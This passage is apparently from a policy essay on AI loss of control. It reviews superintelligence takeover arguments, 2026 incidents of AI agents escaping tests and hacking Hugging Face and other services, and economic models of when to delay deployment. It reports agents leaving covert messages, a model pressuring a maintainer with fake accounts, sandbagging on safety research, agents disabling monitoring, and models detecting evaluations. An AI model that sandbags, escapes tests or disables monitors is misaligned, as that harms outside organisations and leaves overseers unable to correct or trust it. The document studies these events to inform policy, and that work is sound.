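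Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is paramount. He deliberately excludes measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he expects to be a critical part of any response, and he assumes that countries have not planned together. His study therefore doesn't rule out containment, but it shows that a government has no good last resort if it waits until a hostile system has spread around the world.

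Once control was lost, suing or fining the developer would not affect the system, and ordering the developer to switch it off would be pointless, so legal measures would have to take effect earlier. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading during a crash, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. Companies and governments could install these now without much political difficulty. Shutting down national infrastructure to stop a hostile system would need authority at the highest level, and it would be dangerous to wait until a crisis had started to settle who had that authority.

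Prevention may also fail. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts were not very optimistic about them.

### Whether people could stop a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think all these plans would fail against a superintelligence. It would think much faster than people and could run many copies of itself. If it wanted something people would object to, it would have reason to appear cooperative until it no longer needed them, so nobody would know when to cut the power. It might also use methods people had never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to Aztec soldiers watching the first Spanish ships arrive, who had no reason to expect that the strangers' sticks could kill from a distance.

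They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. Someone who plays chess against the best computer program can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but can still predict that it will win. On this argument, finding a flaw in one takeover story is little comfort, because a superintelligence could find the same flaw and choose another route.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system's power depends on the access people give it as well as on its intelligence. They expect familiar security practices, such as limiting permissions and monitoring what a system does, to remain useful, and they expect defenders to use AI too. Vermeer suggests the defenders' AI might have an advantage, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to steal computing power from scattered machines.

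Gruetzemacher argues that people can defend against a superintelligence without outsmarting it if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. For example, people could keep hand-operated power switches or require cryptographic authorisation before machines act. If enough of these defences held, a loss of control that would have been permanent might be reversible, though still extremely damaging.

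The chess comparison is less one-sided than it appears, because a strong human player can beat the best program if the program starts without its queen. People currently control the power stations, chip factories and data centres, which is a very large head start. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people may give up much of that control because they want AI to run these things, and that a superintelligence could persuade somebody to hand over the rest. Defenders' AI would help only if people could trust it. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much intelligence can achieve and partly on what people will still control when they need it.

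The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found experts divided over whether AI would ever have the abilities needed to escape human control and whether monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. In February 2026, it judged that systems at the time could not operate autonomously for long enough to cause a severe loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents worked outside their limits for days, though they were nowhere near resisting every attempt to stop them.

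Exercises could provide better evidence. Researchers could release AI attackers into isolated copies of real networks and ask AI-assisted defenders to remove every copy of the attacker and restore normal service. Both camps expect defenders to beat weak attackers, so a single victory would prove little. Researchers would need to measure how the result changes as the attackers become more capable than the defenders' AI. Suppose defenders regained control in 95% of trials against an equally capable attacker, 90% against one a generation ahead and 85% against one two generations ahead. This would support the view that physical control and preparation matter a lot. If the figures were 95%, 60% and 10%, Yudkowsky and Soares's view would seem much more plausible.

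Governments could also run drills to see whether operators can disconnect a large data centre within minutes. Such tests would not settle whether control could be regained, because nobody can safely include a superintelligence in them. Models also regularly recognise when they are being tested, and a system trying to escape might not use its full abilities in a drill. But if people failed to stop today's systems, that would be strong evidence that they should not count on stopping more capable ones.

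### When nobody can afford to take decisions back

People could also lose control without any system escaping. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, people lose much of their influence over the institutions that govern them. The losses can reinforce each other, for example when companies that profit from automation lobby against limits on it.

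Each step in handing decisions to AI can be sensible for whoever takes it. A bank that lets AI decide on loans may save money and make fewer mistakes. If it later wants people to decide again, it will have higher costs than its competitors, and it may no longer employ anyone who knows how. All the banks could switch back together, but they would need a law to force them, and a country that passed one might lose business to countries that hadn't.

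There is already some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. Hospitals could probably reverse a loss of that size with training. Restoring the skill would be harder if a whole generation of doctors had never learned to work without AI.

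*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively handing over control as a form of loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control even if no AI gains it, because the disruption that AI causes may be enough. There might then be no hostile system to fight and no single company to blame. To recover, legislators and employers in several countries would have to work together to retrain people and rebuild institutions, which would probably take many years.

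This is a problem for anyone who relies on liability, because there is no single event to sue over. If a bank's AI wrongly refused someone a loan, that person could sue the bank, but no court could award damages for society's growing dependence on AI. Successful lawsuits might even speed up that dependence, because if AI made fewer mistakes than people, a company that wanted to avoid being sued would hand it more decisions. A judge could order one government agency to put people back in charge of its decisions, but could not do the same for a whole economy.

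The argument is also awkward for supporters of early rules, because there is no clear deadline for acting. A ban on superintelligence would not stop people from becoming dependent on weaker systems. A ban on delegating decisions to AI would prevent many useful things today, and nobody could say how much delegation would be too much. People who prefer gradual adaptation have more time in this case, but they assume that society will notice its mistakes and remain able to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that ability to weaken.

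The outcome is not inevitable. People might keep the vote and own the AI systems, and they could use AI to defend their interests. Legislators could also write rules that don't require anyone to identify the point of no return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations check whether their staff depend too much on AI. A law could require hospitals, power companies and government agencies to hold these drills every year and prove that they could still run essential services without AI.

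## Would smaller accidents give warning in time?

Charging developers for near misses works only if near misses happen, and gradual adaptation works only if people learn from small accidents before a large one. Both depend on early warnings that people notice and act on. In 2026 four of the largest AI developers confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, which provides some evidence of how such warnings work in practice.

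### The incidents of 2026

The first cases drew no public attention at the time. In May, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and RubyGems, a public collection of code for programmers, and used them to share test answers. These were the two earlier break-ins that OpenAI kept quiet about until outsiders found them.

In OpenAI's timeline, an agent in training left a message for other agents on May 12, and another reached the internet on May 26. The company had permitted neither, and an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about related activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By July 4 the agents were so active that an internal service crashed. The security team rebuilt it, but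 the people leading the work did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The team finished on July 8, and the agents were back on the internet the same day.

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. California later alleged that hundreds of them took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. Until July 19 they also moved through OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including some for the company's security monitoring.

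Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous system had attacked it. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible, ten days after the break-in began, as Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI says a security alert on July 19 led it to the agents and, a day later, to the connection with Hugging Face, but according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Hugging Face told OpenAI. Either way, OpenAI did not recognise its part in the attack until about a week after it ended. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, as Porcaro pointed out. On July 28, after Reuters had reported one other breach, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached several other services.

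AISI's accident also happened in July. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI says no harm resulted. It later replayed the situation many times and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

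Anthropic at first reported three incidents, according to TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, and disclosed four more between July 30 and September 9. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

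Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta was still investigating in mid-September and had promised to publish more, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

OpenAI's own total kept growing, and by November it had told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. The complaint also says OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The cases it lists include the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites.

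### Who noticed, and who could have stopped it

These warnings came early. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face, and the company could still switch them off at any time. But the team that saw the problem in May did not get the warning to the people who handled the crash in July. OpenAI admits that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

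In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too soon and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots about the confusing instructions that had misled the crew. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died. American authorities then created a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

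AI developers have no equivalent reporting system, and OpenAI's warning did not even spread within the company. Still, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and that announcement may have led them to check their own tests. If so, publicity partly served the purpose of a reporting system, but only after an outsider had been hacked.

OpenAI already ran monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on the tests in question. The company estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. During one training run, agents also probed their surroundings for unintended shortcuts more and more often, and OpenAI sometimes rewarded them for succeeding. It discovered this trend only when it went back over the training records.

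For the most severe alerts, the company now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the June 27 alert might have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in if somebody had classed it as severe.

Outsiders found much of the rest. Independent researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases, Hugging Face detected its own intruder, and reporters drew out further disclosures. This is somewhat encouraging, because a developer cannot easily keep every accident secret. But outsiders can find only what an agent does outside the developer's systems, and they depend on the developer to learn what happened inside them. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face case, but it restricted their access, limited their time and kept the final say over what they published.

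### What the law did next

Delangue said Hugging Face decided not to sue because it lacked the resources, and he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. That was sensible for a small company with modest losses, but it is a problem for any system that relies on victims to sue. The victim of a near miss has little to gain from a lawsuit unless the law adopts something like Weil's punitive damages.

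Public officials had more resources. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August. Montana, a coalition of 15 other states, and California also demanded information about whether the company had broken consumer protection law. California says OpenAI answered its subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, joined in at the end of September. News of its investigation came one day after technology leaders signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over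 recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Legislators wrote laws against such practices to catch companies that cheat their customers, and Hugging Face was not complaining as a customer, so the agency might have to build its case on what the developers told the public about safety. It also cannot usually fine a company for a first violation. It normally obtains an order first, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

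California went further on November 16, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-ins. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" because it put infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state also accuses the company of misleading people about its testing. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

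The nuisance claim is interesting because it concerns danger to the public as well as damage already done, which brings it closer to Weil's scheme than an ordinary lawsuit would be. The money is another matter. California is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the fine would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If the judge instead counted every person whom the company misled, and there were a million of them, it would be $2.5 billion. California courts decide case by case what counts as a violation, so a developer planning its next test cannot know which figure to expect. Neither figure has anything to do with how bad the accident could have been.

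By early December, nobody had reported a penalty or judgment against any developer over the break-ins, which is unsurprising because California's suit was less than three weeks old. But Weil's calculation depends on the chance that a near miss leads to a successful lawsuit, and none of the many near misses in 2026 had yet led to one.

The companies reacted faster than the courts. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and delayed one of them, Astra. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, at what the company called significant cost. No court or statute had forced either company to act. They may have feared lawsuits, bad publicity or the models themselves, and nobody outside can tell which mattered most. The pauses were temporary.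 OpenAI had released Astra by November, when California filed its suit.

### Whether warning signs could be hidden

The July agents did little to hide their actions. More worryingly, a dangerous model might look safe until it is too late to stop it, leaving no near misses to learn from or sue over. Two findings from late 2026 are relevant to this possibility.

The first is OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on November 4. Staff had noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra did not disclose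 that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

A gap like this is hard to notice while working on a project. Astra failed at least 84% of the items of each kind, so one more failure would not stand out. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a researcher would need about 500 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Safety teams also use models to build the monitors that are supposed to catch other models. If a model does worse work on those monitors without disclosing it, the next warning is slightly less likely to reach the team.

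The drop may be less worrying than it seems, because it went together with ethical doubts and some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. Secretly putting less effort into work it objects to is very different from plotting to escape. But the company did not find the exact cause, and the gap grew during training, so there is little reason to assume it will stay small. California's complaint adds a more direct example, also from OpenAI's own reporting. In October the company said it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

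AISI also examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model in its July accident. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that in 96% of cases this version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. It may behave better when it suspects a test, as people do when they think an inspector is watching.

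Suppose that a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests. Statisticians could then be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, of the time. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show what it does when it suspects nothing. The same rule now gives

3 ÷ 40 = 7.5%,

so the evidence of good behaviour is 25 times weaker. This is the pessimistic extreme. A model can mention that it might be in a test without changing what it does, and in that case all 1,000 results still count.

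Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and the models attacked real companies partly because they kept treating everything as unreal. A model that wrongly assumes it is in a test may be reckless in the real world, but at least the accidents it causes are visible. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is harder to catch, because its developer would see nothing wrong until after release.

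Newer models seem to behave better. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and tested how often its models would use passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, an article from Help Net Security. The twelvefold drop between two versions of one model suggests that Anthropic learned something from the summer. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models also attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested, and it is difficult to know how much of the improvement depends on that. Researchers could learn more by comparing behaviour in the runs where a model voiced no suspicion, but they would need a great many runs with a model that is suspicious 96% of the time.

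The best evidence for optimism is that organisations have disclosed the problems they found. After its staff became suspicious, OpenAI looked for the underperformance, measured it and published an embarrassing result. AISI and Anthropic did much the same with their own accidents. The public learned of all these warnings because somebody inside an organisation noticed a problem and the organisation chose to report it. These cases show that current models cannot reliably hide such behaviour from people who look carefully, but the number of undetected problems remains unknown.

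### How fast legislators move, and how fast AI does

A warning comes in time only if people can finish responding before the greater danger arrives. Two estimates from November 2026 suggest people may have less time than they thought.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data from Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. The public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might help other developers speed up. That reason is understandable, but legislators therefore have to take an important warning partly on trust.

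Five days later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's contributors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months.

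These forecasts could easily be wrong. Before the update, the AI Futures Project author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and a forecast that changed so much in one update may change back. The update also relied mainly on an estimate of acceleration at a single company. METR measured well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues would expect AI to look more impressive than in open-ended research.

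The table shows the time between well-known accidents and the main American laws that followed them. The last column shows how much the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone would grow in that time if it kept doubling every 4.7 months, the trend that AISI cited.

| Accident | Law | Time taken | Growth in length of hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisonous medicine kills more than 100 Americans, autumn 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months | 3 times |
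| West Germany withdraws thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, November 1961 | Kefauver-Harris Amendment, October 1962 | 10 months | 4 times |
| The tanker Exxon Valdez spills oil in Alaska, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | 12 times |
| Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon, June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months | 46 times |
| The first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, October 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, December 2020 | 26 months | 46 times |

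A law would arrive in March 2027 at the fastest of these speeds, in December 2027 at the middle one and in September 2028 at the slowest, counting from OpenAI's announcement on July 21, 2026. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, only the fastest law would come comfortably before AI that can replace the best researchers. If that AI arrives five years later than forecast, a law passed at any of these speeds would come comfortably before it.

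The comparison leaves out accidents that led to no major law, which makes legislators look more responsive than they were. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, Congress never passed a general law on the safety of offshore drilling. Most of the accidents in the table also did terrible damage before legislators acted. The first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people and was widely known in aviation, yet regulators let the aircraft keep flying, and less than five months later a second crash killed 157 more.

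Thalidomide is the most hopeful precedent. Frances Kelsey, an American official, had refused to approve the drug, so the United States escaped most of the harm that Europe suffered. Congress still tightened the law within three months of the near miss reaching the newspapers. It could move quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on drug legislation since 1959. Similarly, a bill had been stuck in Congress for about four years when the poisonings that led to the 1938 act happened. In both cases, the accident won votes for legislation that had already been drafted.

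Congress had several AI bills before it by the end of November 2026 but had passed none. Some leave technical details for later. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, for example, would give government agencies six months to publish safety standards. If Congress acted as quickly as it did in 1938 and the agencies met that deadline, the standards would appear in September 2027, about 14 months after the Hugging Face disclosure.

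Governments can also respond without new legislation. About 11 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents, well ahead of any law in the table. According to Curi, the force was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Officials can act quickly this way, but another administration can drop the policy just as quickly.

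Warnings did come in 2026, repeatedly and from several companies, while people could still switch the systems off. This supports Weil's view that there was no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare. Developers responded to some extent, although OpenAI took its own warnings seriously only after its agents had hacked another company. The warnings have not yet changed the law, and have so far led to investigations, unfinished lawsuits and bills. Anyone who relies on gradual adaptation has to hope that the next models will be at least as easy to catch. The July agents crashed a server and left messages where any engineer could have read them, yet OpenAI did not find out what they were doing until July 19.

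## How early does it pay to act?

Legislators who respond to a warning have to decide how much delay is justified. Holding back an AI system that seems dangerous deprives people of its benefits, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, when the irreversible step they considered was building on wild land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

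Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an authority that must decide whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how much people will later value it. The authority can preserve the land now and build there later, but once it builds, it cannot get the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher found that the chance to learn more gives preservation an extra value, which a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Efficient policy will therefore generally restrict development to some extent. This holds even if the authority is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

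Economists call this extra value option value or, more precisely, quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. If they could easily undo the commitment, or would learn nothing by waiting, the option value would be zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has a new AI system that would bring society a benefit of 20 if it is good and a loss of 200 if it is bad. The unit does not matter. There is a 5% chance that the system is bad, and each period of delay reduces the benefit of a good system by 1. A government can let the company deploy now or make it wait for one period.

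| Choice | If good (95%) | If bad (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −200 | 9 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 19 | 0 | 18.05 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 19 | −200 | 8.05 |
| Deploy now and stop any harm early | 20 | −10 | 18.5 |

Deploying now has a positive average value, so a government that considered only the average would allow it. But waiting is worth twice as much if the government learns whether the system is good or bad, because it can then block a bad system and lose only one period of benefits from a good one. If the government learns nothing by waiting, the company takes the same risk a period later and society is slightly worse off.

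Most delays would fall somewhere between these cases. Write *r* for the chance that a period of waiting reveals the truth. Waiting is worth 8.05 + 10*r*, which is more than 9 once *r* exceeds 9.5%. More generally, if *p* is the chance that the system is bad, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of delaying a good system, waiting pays when

*r* × *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The left side is the average loss waiting prevents, and the right side is the average benefit it postpones. This holds if the system would be worth deploying without further information.

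The table's last row shows the case where people can stop the harm after losing 10. Deploying now would then be worth 18.5, slightly more than waiting for perfect information, so correcting afterwards is the better policy, as people who prefer gradual adaptation maintain. But people need to be confident that correction would work. If waiting has an even chance of revealing the truth, deploying now is better only if they are more than 85% sure that they could stop the harm at 10 rather than lose the full 200.

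The answer also depends on how likely the danger is. With these payoffs, someone who puts the chance of a bad system below about 0.5% should deploy now rather than wait, even for perfect information. Someone who puts it above 9.1% should not deploy without learning more, because deploying would lose value on average. Two people who accept this reasoning can therefore want opposite policies because their estimates differ by a few percentage points.

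### Rules can sink costs too

Option value can also count against early rules. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, for instance when it requires equipment that has only one use. If a government makes AI companies build special testing centres and the danger turns out not to exist, the companies can't recover what they spent.

Suppose making the company wait also costs 3 in unrecoverable spending. Waiting then pays only if the chance of learning exceeds 39.5%, about four times the earlier figure. A rule that outlives its purpose can do more harm. If waiting reveals the truth after one period but legislators take ten periods to lift the rule, a good system is worth only 10 by then. The policy's average value falls to 9.5, barely above the 9 from deploying at once. Klonick's warning that AI rules will be hard to replace therefore matters even to people who are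 very worried about AI.

The possible losses still differ greatly in size. The government in the example can waste 3, or even 10, while a bad system causes a loss of 200. This difference is a reason to accept some wasted effort, though not an unlimited amount.

Delaying legislation is also different from delaying the technology. If a company is about to deploy a system, a legislature that waits has in effect chosen the first row of the table. If no company can build the dangerous system yet, the legislature can postpone the expensive restrictions and lose nothing, provided it can act before someone builds it. Laws can take more than two years to follow even a well-known accident, so it makes sense to draft the law and train the inspectors early, even if the restrictions can wait.

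### If time itself brings knowledge

The example doesn't cover how people learn whether a system is bad. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume they learn as time passes. In their model, every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. A more capable technology does more damage. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none will happen, regardless of how many industries use the technology.

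They conclude that industries should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what an industry produces. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points.

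If the technology raises growth by 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, a better technology is adopted more slowly, even though it is more attractive, because faster improvement also makes it more dangerous. People who expect a long and very prosperous future also lose comparatively little by starting it a few years late.

The worked example gives a similar pattern on a smaller scale. If each period of waiting has an even chance of exposing a bad system, the best plan is to wait three periods and then deploy, which is worth 14.9 on average. The loss from waiting a fourth period would exceed the gain, because the first three would already have exposed most bad systems.

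Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on using the technology, set separately for each industry, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Charging companies after a disaster would in principle give them much the same incentive. Acemoglu and Lensman set that option aside partly because companies might not believe they would be charged, since by then the charge would no longer change what anyone did.

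The model fits loss of control less well than it fits the use of AI in schools. It assumes that a technology damages only industries that have adopted it, which would make an unreleased system harmless, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Learning also takes decades in the illustration, while some forecasters expect AI to overtake the best human researchers within about a year. Most importantly, a year without trouble is reassuring only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused some by then. If the danger begins at a capability level that no system has reached, we learn very little about it from years without a disaster.

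### If people learn only by using it

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning. Some harms become visible only when people use a technology, so a government that holds it back may learn nothing by waiting. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of noticing a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses that the government has allowed.

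Gans finds that if people can undo adoption, the need to learn favours adopting AI faster. Even a government that expects AI to do more harm than good may want to try it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3. The average result in the first period is a loss of 0.2. But full use reveals whether the damage is real, and the government keeps the technology only if it is harmless, so the average gain in the second period is 0.6, which outweighs the first loss.

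When adoption is irreversible, the answer depends on what the government believed beforehand. An optimistic government should start with less AI than it would if it could learn nothing, while a pessimistic one may allow a limited trial of something it would otherwise have refused. The government in the worked example is optimistic, since deployment is worth 9 to it. Suppose that it can allow a fraction of the deployment in the first period, that the chance of noticing a problem equals that fraction, and that the loss from a bad system is proportional to the fraction if deployment stops there. The government's best choice is to allow about 55% of the deployment at first, which is worth about 11 on average, compared with 9 for allowing all of it and 8.05 for allowing none.

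This is a strong argument for cautious trials of ordinary products, but it holds only if a small trial does little harm. If one copy of a system could cause the whole loss of 200, the government would run the full risk by allowing any trial. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says that much of the concern about catastrophe relates to more general forms of AI than those in use. The model therefore gives little reason to release a system to find out whether it will escape everyone's control.

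A laboratory test avoids this problem if it reveals the danger while keeping the system contained. Gans notes that such tests work well for drugs and buildings but less well where a technology interacts with human behaviour. Testing for loss of control is harder still because recent models often suspect they are being tested. A pause may be worth much more if developers use it to build better tests. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, similarly explains that the reason to pause is to learn about the harms during the pause.

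Gans also suggests keeping several kinds of AI under development, so that regulators have an alternative if the main kind proves harmful. Early choices in nuclear power followed military needs rather than safety or efficiency, and the industry then found it hard to switch designs. Funding research into alternative AI designs would keep the option of switching open without slowing any developer.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

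People probably learn about AI both by waiting and by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and adds a company that may know more than the regulator and may not care enough about harm to others. The regulator can choose taxes, bans or more complicated schemes, but it does not know what the company will learn or exactly what the company wants.

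They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, and leaves the company alone below it. The regulator benefits from letting the company go slower than the cap, because a company that does so has probably seen a reason for caution, whereas one that wants to go faster may simply be ignoring other people's losses. If the number of technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

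The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows the need for a firm limit more clearly. If disasters are rare but extreme, each month without one makes a developer a little more optimistic. It may become optimistic enough to continue when the public, with the same beliefs, would want it to stop. Suppose the developer in the worked example gains the full 20 if its system is good but can lose only 10 if it is bad, because 10 is all it owns. It will deploy as long as the chance of a bad system is below 67%, but society loses on average once that chance exceeds 9.1%. A tax on development may not close this gap, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for the public.

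Koh and Sanguanmoo prove what kind of rule to use, but they leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to enforce them. The right cap is the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, so a poorly informed regulator will set the limit badly.

In June 2026 they wrote that a 2023 open letter, which asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The break-in at Hugging Face came the following month, though it was far from the catastrophe the signatories feared. In any case, hindsight is a poor way to judge whether to wait. In the worked example, deploying at once turns out better than waiting 95% of the time, even though waiting for the truth is worth twice as much on average.

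### Delay that costs lives

So far, this section has set the loss from a period of delay at only 1. Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2002 that nobody can learn from an extinction, now stresses that the loss could be enormous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

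In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising this to about 1,400 years, but there is a chance *x* that it kills everybody at once. Building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

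Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk, because people could wait for safety research to reduce it. When he includes the option of waiting, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The delay is shorter if safety research progresses very fast, because the system is soon safe enough, or very slowly, because waiting then achieves little. A preference for benefits that come sooner, or a reluctance to gamble with one's remaining years, generally makes the best delay longer.

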